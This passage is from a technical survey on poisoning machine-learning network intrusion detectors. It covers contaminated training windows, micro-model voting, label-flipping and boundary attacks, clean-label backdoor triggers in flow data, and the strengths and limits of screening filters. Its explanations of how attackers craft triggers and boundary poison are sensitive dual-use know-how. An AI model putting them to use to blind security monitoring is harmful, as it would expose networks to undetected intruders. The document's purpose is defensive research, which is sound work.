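The rule is unreliable when bad days are close together. If days 4 and 7 were bad and days 5 and 6 clean, every window from days 2–4 to days 7–9 would fail, just as if all four days were bad. Shorter windows would separate the bad days, but a detector trained on too few days performs badly even if those days are clean.

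UGR'16 shows the same conflict. The recording ends on 26 June, so the last 40-day window begins around 18 May and still contains the botnet. The scores rose noticeably in the last windows but did not return to their earlier level, and the method could not date the end of the contamination. Even a 20-day window would have to begin by 7 June, before the IRC traffic had subsided.

Once a defender has a suspect period, they can test it further by replacing those days in a failing window with the same number of days from a good one, then retraining. If the score recovers, the removed days caused the fall. Somebody then has to examine the traffic from those days to find out why.

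### When the scores mislead

The method needs a test set that has trustworthy labels and includes the type of attack hidden in the training data. UGR'16 had one because its builders had staged attacks over nearly two weeks. KitNET detected none of the UDP port scans in the test set and only 1% of the scans from a single machine, whichever months it trained on. If similar scans had been hidden in the training data, these scores could hardly have fallen further, and the contamination would have gone unnoticed. A company without labelled attacks has to stage its own, and it can only discover contamination that resembles the attacks it stages.

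The test labels may also be wrong. UGR'16's builders marked the provider's ordinary traffic as "background" because they could not rule out attacks in it. Camacho, Wasielewska and colleagues (2023), in *Quality In / Quality Out*, found that label errors make measured performance on UGR'16 uncertain. They also found that fairly small changes to the dataset affected performance much more than the choice of learning method. That supports checking the data before trying another model, but it also means a modest fall in F1 may have many causes.

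A legitimate change in traffic can also cause a drop in score. If a company moves its backups to a cloud service in May, a model trained on May traffic may accept large uploads that it would once have flagged, including an intruder's. The unexplained drop at 3 May could have such a cause. Scores for each attack type help distinguish a legitimate change from a hidden attack, because a hidden attack should mainly harm the detection of similar attacks. On UGR'16, the botnet score fell far more than the others, which fits a hidden botnet. The May traffic was also closer in time to the test data than the March traffic, so ordinary drift should, if anything, have helped the models trained on later windows.

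If contamination runs through the whole recording, there is no clean window to compare with the contaminated ones. The method may also miss gradual poisoning, because each window then differs only slightly from its neighbours. Medina-Arco and colleagues have tested the method on only one dataset and one detector, and not against deliberate poisoning.

Their best score also probably overestimates how well KitNET would perform in use. They compared 108 models on the July and August data and picked the winner from those same results, so its lead may be partly due to chance. A defender should choose the window with one set of staged attacks and report the score on another. The overestimate matters less for locating contamination, because chance is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.08.

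### Letting models from short periods vote

An older method needs no labelled attacks to do the cleaning, and it removes individual records instead of whole periods. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, published in 2008, trained many small models on separate periods of a few hours each. They called these micro-models. Every micro-model then judges each packet in the training data, and the packet's score is the weighted share of models that consider it abnormal:

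score = (1/W) Σ wᵢLᵢ.

*Lᵢ* is 1 if model *i* labels the packet abnormal and 0 otherwise, *wᵢ* is the weight of that model's vote, and *W* is the sum of the weights. The weights can be equal or can depend on how many packets each model was trained on. The program discards packets whose score exceeds a threshold *V* and trains the final detector on the rest.

The method assumes that any one attack appears in only a few periods. With 100 equally weighted models and *V* at 0.45, an attack present in ten periods can get up to 90 votes against it, for a score of 0.90, so the program discards it. An attack present in 60 periods gets at most 40 votes and stays in. For the program to discard an attack, the share of models that have learned it must be smaller than 1 − *V*. Lowering *V* catches attacks that last longer, but it also discards more legitimate traffic that occurs only occasionally.

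Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic to three servers. They trained 100 micro-models on the first 300 hours, cleaned the next 100 hours and tested on the last 100. Their two detectors, Anagram and Payl, flagged unusual byte patterns in packet contents.

| Detector and server | Detection without cleaning | Detection with cleaning | False alarms without cleaning | False alarms with cleaning |
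|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram had missed every attack because the same attacks were in its training data. Cleaning that data solved the problem, but the test sample was small and uniform, with 70 to 99 attack packets per server, all from a few attacks on forum software. The researchers also chose *V* to give the best detection, so these results have the same upward bias as the best window on UGR'16.

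Even these low false-alarm rates produce many false alarms in practice. The www1 test contained about 775,000 packets, so Anagram's 0.10% rate means roughly 775 false alarms, compared with 99 attack packets. The researchers proposed sending flagged packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server, so that analysts wouldn't have to check them.

They also tested the method with its central assumption broken, by putting one attack packet into every training period and into the data to be cleaned. Anagram's detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. To fix this, they proposed that sites share models of the traffic each had discarded. A model from a site that had filtered out the attack could identify it in the poisoned site's data, which restored detection to 100%. Subtracting one model from another took under half a minute, but it roughly doubled the false-alarm rate or raised it further.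 Rechecking the training packets avoided that increase but took between 11 and 33 minutes. Neither approach helps if the attacker poisons every site at once.

Attacks that change their form each time were easier to remove. The researchers added 20 disguised samples of attack code to each of the 100 periods and another 100 samples to the data to be cleaned. Every micro-model rejected all 100 samples in the data to be cleaned, because the disguised samples had too little content in common for any model to learn them as normal.

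*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, a later paper by the same group (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues), studies how to set and update such detectors without a human operator. The voting method seems to lack independent tests, especially on flow records. Its short periods may not suit a detector like KitNET, which needed about 20 days of UGR'16 to work well. Periods of that length would give only five models. If the botnet began in the last days of May, its traffic would be in the training data of two models, and the other three could outvote them at a threshold of 0.45. If it began on 19 May, its traffic would be in the data of three models and would not be removed.

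## Screening individual records in a labelled training set

A defender can identify suspect days by comparing periods of traffic, but an attacker may instead spread poisoned records thinly across every day of a labelled training set. The defender then has to judge each record individually. Filters can automate this, but they also remove clean records, sometimes including the only examples of a real attack.

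### How a few records move the boundary

Suppose a classifier flags every machine that opens more than *t* connections per minute, and training picks the *t* that makes the fewest errors. The training set has ten benign records, one at each count from 1 to 10 connections, and ten attacks, one at each count from 11 to 20. A threshold between 10 and 11 makes no errors. An attacker adds nine records labelled benign, three each at 11, 12 and 13 connections. The old threshold now misclassifies all nine, while a threshold between 13 and 14 misclassifies only the three real attacks at 11, 12 and 13. Training therefore picks the higher threshold, and the detector misses those attacks.

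The same nine records would have no effect if they were placed at 18, 19 and 20 connections. The old threshold would still make nine errors, but a threshold that accepted all the false records would miss ten real attacks.

Most classifiers are trained to reduce the size of their errors as well as the number. Logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary and estimates probabilities, and the support vector machine both use a loss that grows the further a record lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Records with flipped labels that lie far from the boundary therefore influence these models too.

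An attacker can also get the label they want more easily by using records near the boundary. If the defender uses the current detector's verdicts as labels, a record just on the benign side gets a benign label, so the attacker needs no access to the labels.

### BEBP, an early boundary attack on network detectors

In *BEBP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of attack over repeated retraining. Their simulated attacker knew the training data and could see how the detector classified records, but could not change existing records or labels. The attacker took copies of benign records at the edge of the benign region and shifted them towards the attack region, stopping while the detector still accepted them. Each retraining moved the boundary further into the attack region, and the next batch started from the new boundary.

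The researchers used three datasets that were already old. For KDDCUP99 and NSL-KDD, they trained on 6,472 records and evaluated on 6,820. For Kyoto 2006+, they drew 13,292 records from August 2009 traffic. They tested logistic regression, naive Bayes (which combines the probabilities of separate features) and support vector machines with four kernels, which determine the shape of the decision boundary. The table gives accuracy before the attack and after 15 rounds, averaged over ten repetitions.

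| Model | KDDCUP99, before | KDDCUP99, after | NSL-KDD, before | NSL-KDD, after | Kyoto, before | Kyoto, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive Bayes | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| SVM, linear | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| SVM, radial | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| SVM, sigmoid | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
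| SVM, polynomial | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

On the first two datasets, 29% of the evaluation records were benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.29. The polynomial model's accuracy came close to that. The early rounds were much harder to notice. After five, logistic regression's accuracy on NSL-KDD had risen from 0.85 to 0.88.

The attack needed a lot of poison. The paper's poisoning ratio of 7% seems to apply to each round. If the attacker used that full ratio in every round, poison would make up between a quarter and almost two-thirds of the final training set, depending on whether the 7% refers to benign records or to all records. The attack also moved points in a space of normalised features, and the paper does not show that real traffic could produce the resulting points. BEBP is good evidence that boundary records can mislead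 several types of model, but weak evidence about how much poison a modern detector can tolerate.

### Label flipping in botnet detectors

Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, studied an attacker who can write to the database of training flows and wants a new malware variant to go undetected. They trained random forests, neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a record by a vote of the most similar training records. Each detector handled one of seven botnet families, and 15% of its flows were malicious.

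The researchers slightly increased the duration, bytes and packets of known botnet flows to imitate a new variant. The detectors recognised most of these flows at first. The researchers then added some of them to the training data with benign labels and retrained the detectors, and detection fell sharply for all three types of model. They measured the fall on the poisoned flows themselves, so part of it may come from the models memorising those records. Memorisation would still help an attacker whose malware keeps sending nearly identical flows.

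Their defence transforms the data before storing it and reverses the transformation before training. For example, the defender might double every duration and divide every byte count by ten. If an attacker writes a flow of 2 seconds and 240 bytes straight into the database, the reversal turns it into a training record of 1 second and 2,400 bytes, which no longer resembles the malware. This greatly reduced the damage in their tests. It works only while the attacker doesn't know about the transformation, and it doesn't protect against poison that arrives as traffic through the sensor, because the defender's own software converts that correctly.

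### Which models withstand flipped labels

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped between 5% and 25% of labels at random in four security datasets. With 15% flipped in UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network attacks, a single decision tree lost 15.04% of its accuracy and a random forest lost 8.5%. A forest averages the votes of many trees trained on different random samples, so the errors caused by scattered wrong labels partly cancel out.

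The nearest-neighbour results show the same effect. On CIC-IDS-2017 with 25% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 73.5% when the classifier used three neighbours, but only from 99.4% to 90.4% when it used 15. If all of a flow's neighbours truly belong to its class and each has a 25% chance of carrying a flipped label, the majority label will be wrong about 16% of the time with three neighbours and under 2% of the time with 15. The measured losses were larger, and the paper does not explain why.

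The study is less useful for support vector machines. Its attack success rates for them are identical to those for naive Bayes on all four datasets at every poisoning rate, which suggests a copying error. Its only neural network was a perceptron, the simplest kind. The perceptron's accuracy fluctuated as the poisoning rate increased, dropping to 50.98% on one dataset at a poisoning rate of 25%.

Label flips near the decision boundary change the comparison. Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, tested both kinds of flip on data they describe as KDDCUP99. XGBoost is an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

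| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips near the boundary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

After labels near the decision boundary were flipped, the support vector machine flagged every test record as an attack, which made it useless for telling attacks from normal traffic. A support vector machine sets its boundary using the records closest to that boundary, and this attack changed the labels of exactly those records. The tree ensembles were almost unaffected.

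The paper's text states the opposite, that logistic regression was the most resilient model and the random forest the most vulnerable, but its figures do not support this. The paper also gives the rate of random flips as 20% in one place and 10% in another. It defines the boundary attack by a distance instead of a rate, so the two attacks may have changed different numbers of labels.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on how robust random forests are to flipped labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used images, a random forest lost at most 0.0075 of its accuracy with up to 20% of labels flipped, while a linear support vector machine lost 0.0275 with 5% flipped. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels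 rose to about 60%, and that a support vector machine and a neural network were more robust.

Evidence about neural networks on network traffic is limited. Random flips lowered the F1 of Butt and colleagues' eight-layer network by only about 0.02 for each class, and they did not report a boundary test for it. *Impacting Robustness in Deep Learning-Based NIDS through Poisoning Attacks* (2024) added records pushed just across the boundary of a deep detector. It reports an accuracy of 0.93, a false-positive rate of 0.29 and a precision of 0.082. These figures cannot all describe the same test, since the first two imply a precision of at least 0.9.

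Tree ensembles are therefore a sensible choice where random labelling errors are the main concern. However, these studies do not justify skipping screening, because an attacker can hide one botnet with little effect on overall accuracy.

### Outlier removal

Outlier filters remove records that lie unusually far from others with the same label. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) compared two outlier filters with two other kinds of filter on seven small datasets, each with 10% poison. The attack gave each poisoned record a wrong label and then adjusted its features to do as much damage as possible.

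Only one of the datasets, Spambase, concerns security. It describes each email by 57 features, and the training set had about 200 emails. The paper reports errors as shares of the whole training set, which makes them look small. The table converts them into separate shares of the poisoned emails and the clean emails.

| Filter | Poisoned emails caught | Clean emails removed | Poison among removed emails |
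|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to nearby records | 3% | 1% | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | 25% | 5% | 37% |
| Disagreement with nearest neighbours | 49% | 11% | 33% |
| Low probability of the given label | 45% | 3% | 62% |

Every filter missed at least half of the poison. The first two are outlier filters. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are, so it can find an isolated record beside a dense group. The outlier filters did much better on average over all seven datasets, catching 64% and 69% of the poison, but four of those datasets consisted of images. Unlike the other two filters, they need a small amount of trusted data to learn what distances are normal.

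These filters rely on poison lying apart from clean records, but boundary poison and correctly labelled records that carry a backdoor trigger often lie among them. Distance also becomes less informative as the number of features grows, because most records end up roughly equally far apart. Genuine records of a new attack may look exactly like outliers, so the filters may flag them as poison.

### Agreement with nearest neighbours

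The third filter in the table compares each record with the ten most similar records and rejects it if more than 60% of them share a different label. It would reject a flow labelled benign if seven of those ten were labelled malicious, but keep it if only six were.

The rule assumes that most labels in each neighbourhood are right. It caught the most poison on Spambase, but it also removed 11% of the clean emails. Near the boundary between classes, even correctly labelled records have many neighbours from the other class.

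An attacker can defeat the rule by repeating records. If the attacker adds 11 nearly identical flows with the same wrong label, each one's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten, which share its label, so the filter keeps them all. Automated attacks produce thousands of such copies, so a defender should merge near-duplicates before counting neighbours. The rule also fails for very rare attacks. If an attack has only four flows in the training set, each has at most three neighbours of its own kind, and the filter removes all four if the rest of their neighbours are benign.

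### Clustering

Clustering methods group similar records, and the defender removes groups that look suspicious. This relies on poisoned records resembling one another more than they resemble clean ones. Clustering can work without labels, as DBSCAN did in the system-call experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

Some of the best published results come from sound recordings. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. When the researchers assumed the attacker had targeted only one class, the filter usually removed less than 0.5% of the clean data.

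In one test, the filter removed 99% of the poisoned recordings and left 54, which means there had been about 5,400. In the same paper, a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate rise steeply. A defender should therefore judge a filter by the number of poisoned records it leaves behind as well as the percentage it removes.

Clustering fails when poisoned records fall into a large clean group or when a legitimate activity forms its own small group. Network traffic includes many such activities, such as backups, software updates and authorised scans.

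### Unusually high training loss

After training on the suspect data, a model can score the same records again. A common loss for one record is

ℓ = −ln p,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the record's label. If a flow is labelled benign and the model considers that 95% likely, the loss is 0.05. If the model considers it 5% likely, the loss is 3.0. The filter removes the records with the highest losses.

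Müller and colleagues use the probability itself, which gives the same ranking. They sort the records from least to most probable label and cut where the probability rises most steeply, so the defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate. They then retrain on the remaining records and repeat. Confident learning uses a similar signal, but takes it from models that were not trained on that record.

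The method assumes that the model learns the pattern of the clean majority before it memorises the exceptions. In the Spambase test, the method removed fewer clean emails than the nearest-neighbour rule and caught almost as much poison. It raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 before the attack. On unpoisoned Spambase data, it removed 2.5% of the emails without reducing accuracy.

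If a neural network trains for too long, it can learn the wrong labels as well, and they no longer stand out. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which networks fitted completely random labels with no training errors. Müller and colleagues stop training early to avoid this. They also expect their method to do worse when classes differ greatly in size, as is the case in almost every intrusion dataset.

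A defender who removes only high-loss records can miss backdoored ones. A trigger is often easier to learn than the ordinary differences between classes, so the model fits the poisoned records quickly and their loss is low. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a defence for image classifiers that treats records with unusually low loss early in training as suspects.

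### Spectral signatures

A neural network turns each record into a list of internal values before it reaches a verdict. If many poisoned records share a pattern, these values may differ from those of clean records in the same direction. Spectral filtering takes all records with one label, finds the direction in which their internal values vary most, and scores each record by

((h − μ) · v)².

Here *h* stands for the record's internal values, μ is their average for the class, and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. The filter removes the records with the highest scores.

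Poison can distort both the average and the direction. A variant in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* therefore uses robust methods to estimate the average and spread of the clean data, then rescales the values so that no direction dominates merely because clean data varies a lot along it.

The method depends on the poisoned records being numerous and similar enough to stand out in the chosen direction. In a class labelled "malicious", the greatest variation may instead separate port scans from botnet traffic, and the filter would then remove real attacks. Much of the work on spectral filtering concerns images. When Yang and colleagues tested it on Windows malware, it was one of the six defences that gave little protection against Bi-Iocane. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defences, including filters, as largely ineffective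 against clean-label poison.

### Rejecting records that worsen performance

A more direct test measures how a record affects the detector. The defender trains one model with the record and one without it, then compares them on a trusted reference set. If adding the record lowers performance by more than a set amount, the defender rejects it. Nelson and colleagues proposed this test for SpamBayes. Müller and colleagues consider it effective at finding harmful records, but warn that it is slow and can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features.

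Testing records one at a time takes too long for large flow datasets. At one minute per training run, a million records would take almost two years. Testing them in batches of 1,000, grouped by source and day, would take about 17 hours. If a batch fails, the defender can divide it and test the parts.

The method also assumes that each poisoned record or batch does measurable harm. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this is often untrue in security, where an attacker may add only a few records to hide one activity. A single poisoned flow among a million training flows rarely changes the detector's verdict on any flow in a reference set of 1,000. Even a large batch of targeted poison will pass if the reference set doesn't contain the attack the poison is meant to hide.

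The reference set has to be very clean as well. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five filters that compare training images with a set presumed clean. All five stopped working properly when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than guessing. Whether filters for flow data are equally fragile is unknown, but an unchecked sample of old traffic is a poor substitute for a trusted reference set.

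### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Poison is usually rare, so even a fairly accurate filter removes mostly clean records. Suppose a million records include 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 80% of the poison but wrongly flags 5% of the clean records. It removes 800 poisoned records and 49,950 clean ones. Under 2% of what it removes is poison, and 200 poisoned records remain.

In general, if a share π of the records is poisoned, and the filter catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones, the share of poison among the removed records is

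πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps the poison and the catch rate the same and varies only the share of clean records that the filter wrongly flags.

| Clean records wrongly flagged | Clean records removed | Poisoned records removed | Poison among removed records | Poisoned records left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 49,950 | 800 | 1.6% | 200 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 800 | 7.4% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 800 | 44.5% | 200 |

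Removing fewer clean records still leaves the 200 poisoned ones in the training set. The poisoning rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%, but the number of poisoned records can matter more than the rate, as Souly and colleagues found with language models. Nobody has established how many poisoned records it takes to compromise a flow detector.

Filters tend to remove unusual records, including rare attacks, so losing 5% of the clean records can matter more than it would if they were removed at random. Li and colleagues' KDDCUP99 training set had 6,472 records, only 32 of which were examples of attacks in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. A filter that removes 5% of that set removes about 324 records, ten times the size of the class. It could delete all 32 without exceeding its expected removal rate. The new detector would then have no examples of these attacks to learn from,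 though its overall accuracy would barely change.

Defenders should count the records that filtering removes separately for each attack type and source, and compare recall for each attack type before and after filtering. They should also set flagged records aside instead of deleting them, so that they can restore any that turn out to be real attacks.

A filter is much more useful for choosing which records an analyst should review. In the first example, about one in 63 flagged records is poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. An analyst who checks 300 random records from the full set has a 26% chance of finding any poison, compared with 99% if the 300 come from the flagged records. Reviewing all 50,750 flagged records at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, so most defenders can review only a sample or the highest-ranked cases.

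### Choosing a method

The choice of screening method depends mainly on whether the defender has a trusted reference set, mostly reliable labels and time for manual review. High-loss and nearest-neighbour filters need labels that are mostly right, including within the rare classes. Clustering and some outlier filters can work on features alone, but someone then has to identify each unusual group.

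| Trusted reference set | Labels mostly reliable | Time for review | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rank records by loss and neighbour disagreement, review the highest-ranked, and test suspect batches on the reference set |
| Yes | No | Yes | Test batches on the reference set, then cluster the failed batches and review examples from each group |
| Yes | Either | No | Test batches by source and day, and hold back those that lower recall for any attack type |
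| No | Yes | Yes | Rank records by loss and neighbour disagreement, and review rare classes first |
| No | No | Yes | Cluster the records without using labels, relabel examples from each group, and build a reference set |
| No | Either | No | Delete nothing automatically; keep the current detector if the new data looks suspicious |

The last row is cautious because a defender with no reference set and no time for review can't tell whether a filter has helped. *SAGE* notes that filters that work without verified examples tend to discard a lot of clean data.

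Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, combined screening with training on deliberately altered records. Under one attack that poisoned 20% of the data, random forests kept a recall of at least 84.19%. This figure reflects both measures together, so it is not enough to decide which filter to use.

Poisoned records that a review confirms are worth saving separately from the training set. *SAGE* uses a small verified set of examples, some labelled clean and others poisoned, so it does not need a poison-free reference set. Its tests used images, but defenders can apply the same idea to flows by checking whether their filter would have caught the known poison.

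## Searching for backdoors in the training data and the trained model

Filters that judge records one by one catch only poisoned records that look unusual, but the records that teach a backdoor may each look normal. A defender can instead search for the rule the detector has learned. Some methods probe the trained model for a pattern that makes it classify attacks as benign. Others search the training data for a group of records that would teach the model such a pattern.

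### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

Ordinary test data rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoored detector can score almost perfectly on them. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) describes planting a backdoor in a random forest and a neural network, using the UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017 datasets. The trigger was a slight variation among a flow's packets in the time-to-live (TTL), a number in each packet's header that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. Packets in a benign flow nearly always have the same TTL, but both models learned from the poisoned records to treat a flow with a varying TTL as benign.

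On CIC-IDS-2017, both models had an accuracy of at least 0.997 and an F1 of 0.995, yet they classified every triggered attack as benign. On UNSW-NB15, the backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of triggered attacks. Only 7 of that dataset's more than 2 million flows originally had a varying TTL, so even if the backdoor had changed the classification of all seven, accuracy would have changed by less than 0.0004 percentage points.

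A defender who knew the trigger could test for it in minutes, but there are too many possible patterns to try them all. With 80 features and 20 candidate values for each, there are 1,600 one-feature patterns and about 1.26 million two-feature patterns, and some published triggers use eight features.

### Why network triggers are harder to build than image triggers

An attacker can put a trigger in an image by changing a few pixels. Each pixel is a separate input to the model, and the result is still a valid image. A flow detector instead receives statistics that other software has computed from the packets. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) points out that the attacker therefore has to alter the packets so that the trigger survives this computation.

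One added connection also changes several features at once. Suppose a machine makes 40 connections through one port in 30 seconds and sends 200 kilobytes in total. An attacker who wants to raise the total to 300 kilobytes can add a 100-kilobyte transfer, but this also raises the connection count to 41, increases the packet total, and may set a new maximum for bytes or duration. The attacker can only add traffic, so they cannot lower those other values again.

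The added connections must also be valid and arrive together. Severi and colleagues warn that interdependent connections, such as those of an FTP file transfer, may be split between two time windows. A trigger taken from one window could then be incomplete.

### Clean-label backdoors in flow classifiers

Severi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can overcome these obstacles without controlling any labels. Their trigger is a short run of connections that sets the detector's most informative features to values more typical of malicious traffic. The attacker adds these connections to benign traffic so that the detector learns to associate this combination of values with the benign class. Later, the attacker adds the same connections to hostile traffic.

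The simulated attacker knew which features the detector used and had 15% of the researchers' test data. The main experiments used the Neris botnet recordings from CTU-13, a public dataset of about 9 million connections from a university network. Other experiments used botnet traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and application traffic from ISCX 2016. In the ISCX experiments, the attacker disguised video as file transfers or chat. The attacker targeted a neural network and a gradient-boosting model, which combines decision trees as XGBoost does. On clean CTU-13 data, the neural network had an F1 of 0.927 and the gradient-boosting model 0.959.

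The most successful version of the attack on gradient boosting achieved the 70% success rate mentioned earlier with 0.1% of training records poisoned, and about 95% with 1% poisoned. On average, the attacks on CTU-13 changed F1 on clean data by less than 0.037. The researchers do not report how many CTU-13 records these poisoning rates represent. In the chat experiment, 0.1% would have been a single record, so they used higher rates.

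They also tried to make the trigger less conspicuous. A reduced version left out unnecessary connections, and a generated version used a statistical model to fill the fields the trigger did not need with values common in benign traffic. All versions succeeded more than 80% of the time against gradient boosting once the poisoning rate reached 0.5%. The neural network was more resistant, with success rates of about 70% for the full trigger, 40% for the reduced one and over 70% for the generated one.

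Part of that last figure comes from evasion. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the generated trigger often misled the neural network even when the training data was not poisoned.

The attack was much less effective when the neural network used features from an autoencoder trained without labels to compress blocks of 100 connections.

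| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Change in F1 on clean data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.066 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| 4% | 0.362 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.406 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.634 | 0.007 |

The attacker needed far more poisoned data here, as well as a trigger of 50 connections that filled half of each block. An attacker who could supply a tenth of the training records would still succeed more than half the time. The experiment also replaced the 30-second windows with blocks of connections, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole difference.

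### How well the poison was hidden

Severi and colleagues then checked whether an isolation forest could find the poisoned records. This anomaly detector splits the data at random and treats records as unusual if it can separate them with few splits. They trained it on clean records equal to 10% of the training set. With 1% poison, its F1 score was between 0.012 and 0.019.

If 1% of the examined records were poisoned, flagging every record would give an F1 of about 0.02, so the isolation forest's classifications were useless. Its ranking was slightly better, with an area under the precision-recall curve (which averages precision over all possible thresholds) between 0.045 and 0.099, compared with about 0.01 for a random ranking. An analyst who started with the highest-ranked records would find poisoned records sooner than by searching at random, but would mostly review clean ones.

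The researchers also measured how much poisoning changed the distribution of each connection field, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The average distance stayed well below 0.24, the distance between the clean training and test data. This is weak evidence that the trigger is inconspicuous, because a small amount of poison can hardly change the overall distribution. If added connections made up 1% of the log, the distance could not exceed about 0.07 even if they looked nothing like the other traffic.

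The attacker in these experiments inserted connections into recorded logs instead of sending them through a working network. The researchers acknowledge that the generated connections might break the rules of TCP, in which case no real machine could produce them.

### Searching one feature at a time

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, propose a way to find which feature carries the trigger. They planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and report that poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or 10 records per million, was enough. They do not give the size of their training set.

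How much poisoned data a backdoor needs depends on the attack and the feature used as the trigger. In one test on password-guessing traffic, the backdoor worked on 28% of attacks when 0.001% of training records were poisoned, 79% at 0.002% and all of them at 0.005%, which is 50 records per million. Features that measure the time between packets were effective triggers at the lowest rates, while packets per second needed more poison. A trigger combining two packet-rate features worked almost every time, even at the lowest rates tested. In the two-feature tests, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 0.97.

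To find the trigger, the defender takes flows that the detector does not classify as benign and changes one feature at a time, in three ways:

- add the same amount to every flow's value
- replace every value with the same number
- replace each value with one drawn at random from benign flows

For each feature, the program records the smallest change that makes the detector classify a set share of the flows, such as 80%, as benign. It also records the highest success rate.

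These results alone are misleading because clean detectors are also sensitive to some features. In one example, the search found 20 features that could fool the detector with smaller changes than the rate of packets sent back to the client, which was one of the study's trigger features.

Spelter and colleagues therefore train a reference model with the same structure on a small trusted dataset, and run the same search on it. They use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. The trusted data should not contain the trigger, so the reference model should not learn the backdoor. For each feature, the program calculates two differences between the models. *D* is the difference in the size of the change needed, divided by the largest such difference for any feature. *A* is the difference in the highest success rate, scaled in the same way. The feature's score is

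(D + A + √(D² + A²)) / 3.

The table gives the highest scores for two of the poisoned models.

| Actual trigger | Feature | Difference in change needed | Difference in success rate | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flow duration | Flow duration | 5.80 | 0.1625 | 1.070 |
| Flow duration | Shortest active period | 0.00 | 0.1850 | 0.667 |
| Flow duration | Variation in time between packets | 3.96 | 0.0350 | 0.527 |
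| Total time between backward packets | Backward packets per second | 3.38 | 0.0985 | 0.914 |
| Total time between backward packets | Total time between backward packets | 3.24 | 0.0985 | 0.889 |
| Total time between backward packets | Longest time between backward packets | 0.00 | 0.1685 | 0.667 |

For flow duration, *D* is 5.80/5.80, or 1, and *A* is 0.1625/0.1850, or 0.878. The square root is then 1.331, and the score is (1 + 0.878 + 1.331)/3, or 1.070, so the search found this trigger clearly.

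It did less well on the other model, where the actual trigger scored 0.889 and ranked second, behind a feature that scored 0.914. The researchers call the separation between poisoned and other features "unambiguous", but that is true only of the gap between the second and third features. A defender who investigated only the top feature would have picked the wrong one, although the top two features are closely related because both depend on the timing of the same packets.

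A more serious problem is that some feature will get a high score even if both models are clean, unless they respond to every feature in exactly the same way. The feature with the largest difference in the change needed has a *D* of 1, so its score is at least (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.667. The study gives no scores for an unpoisoned model. A defender could estimate how much clean models normally differ by training several reference models on different samples of trusted data and comparing their unscaled differences.

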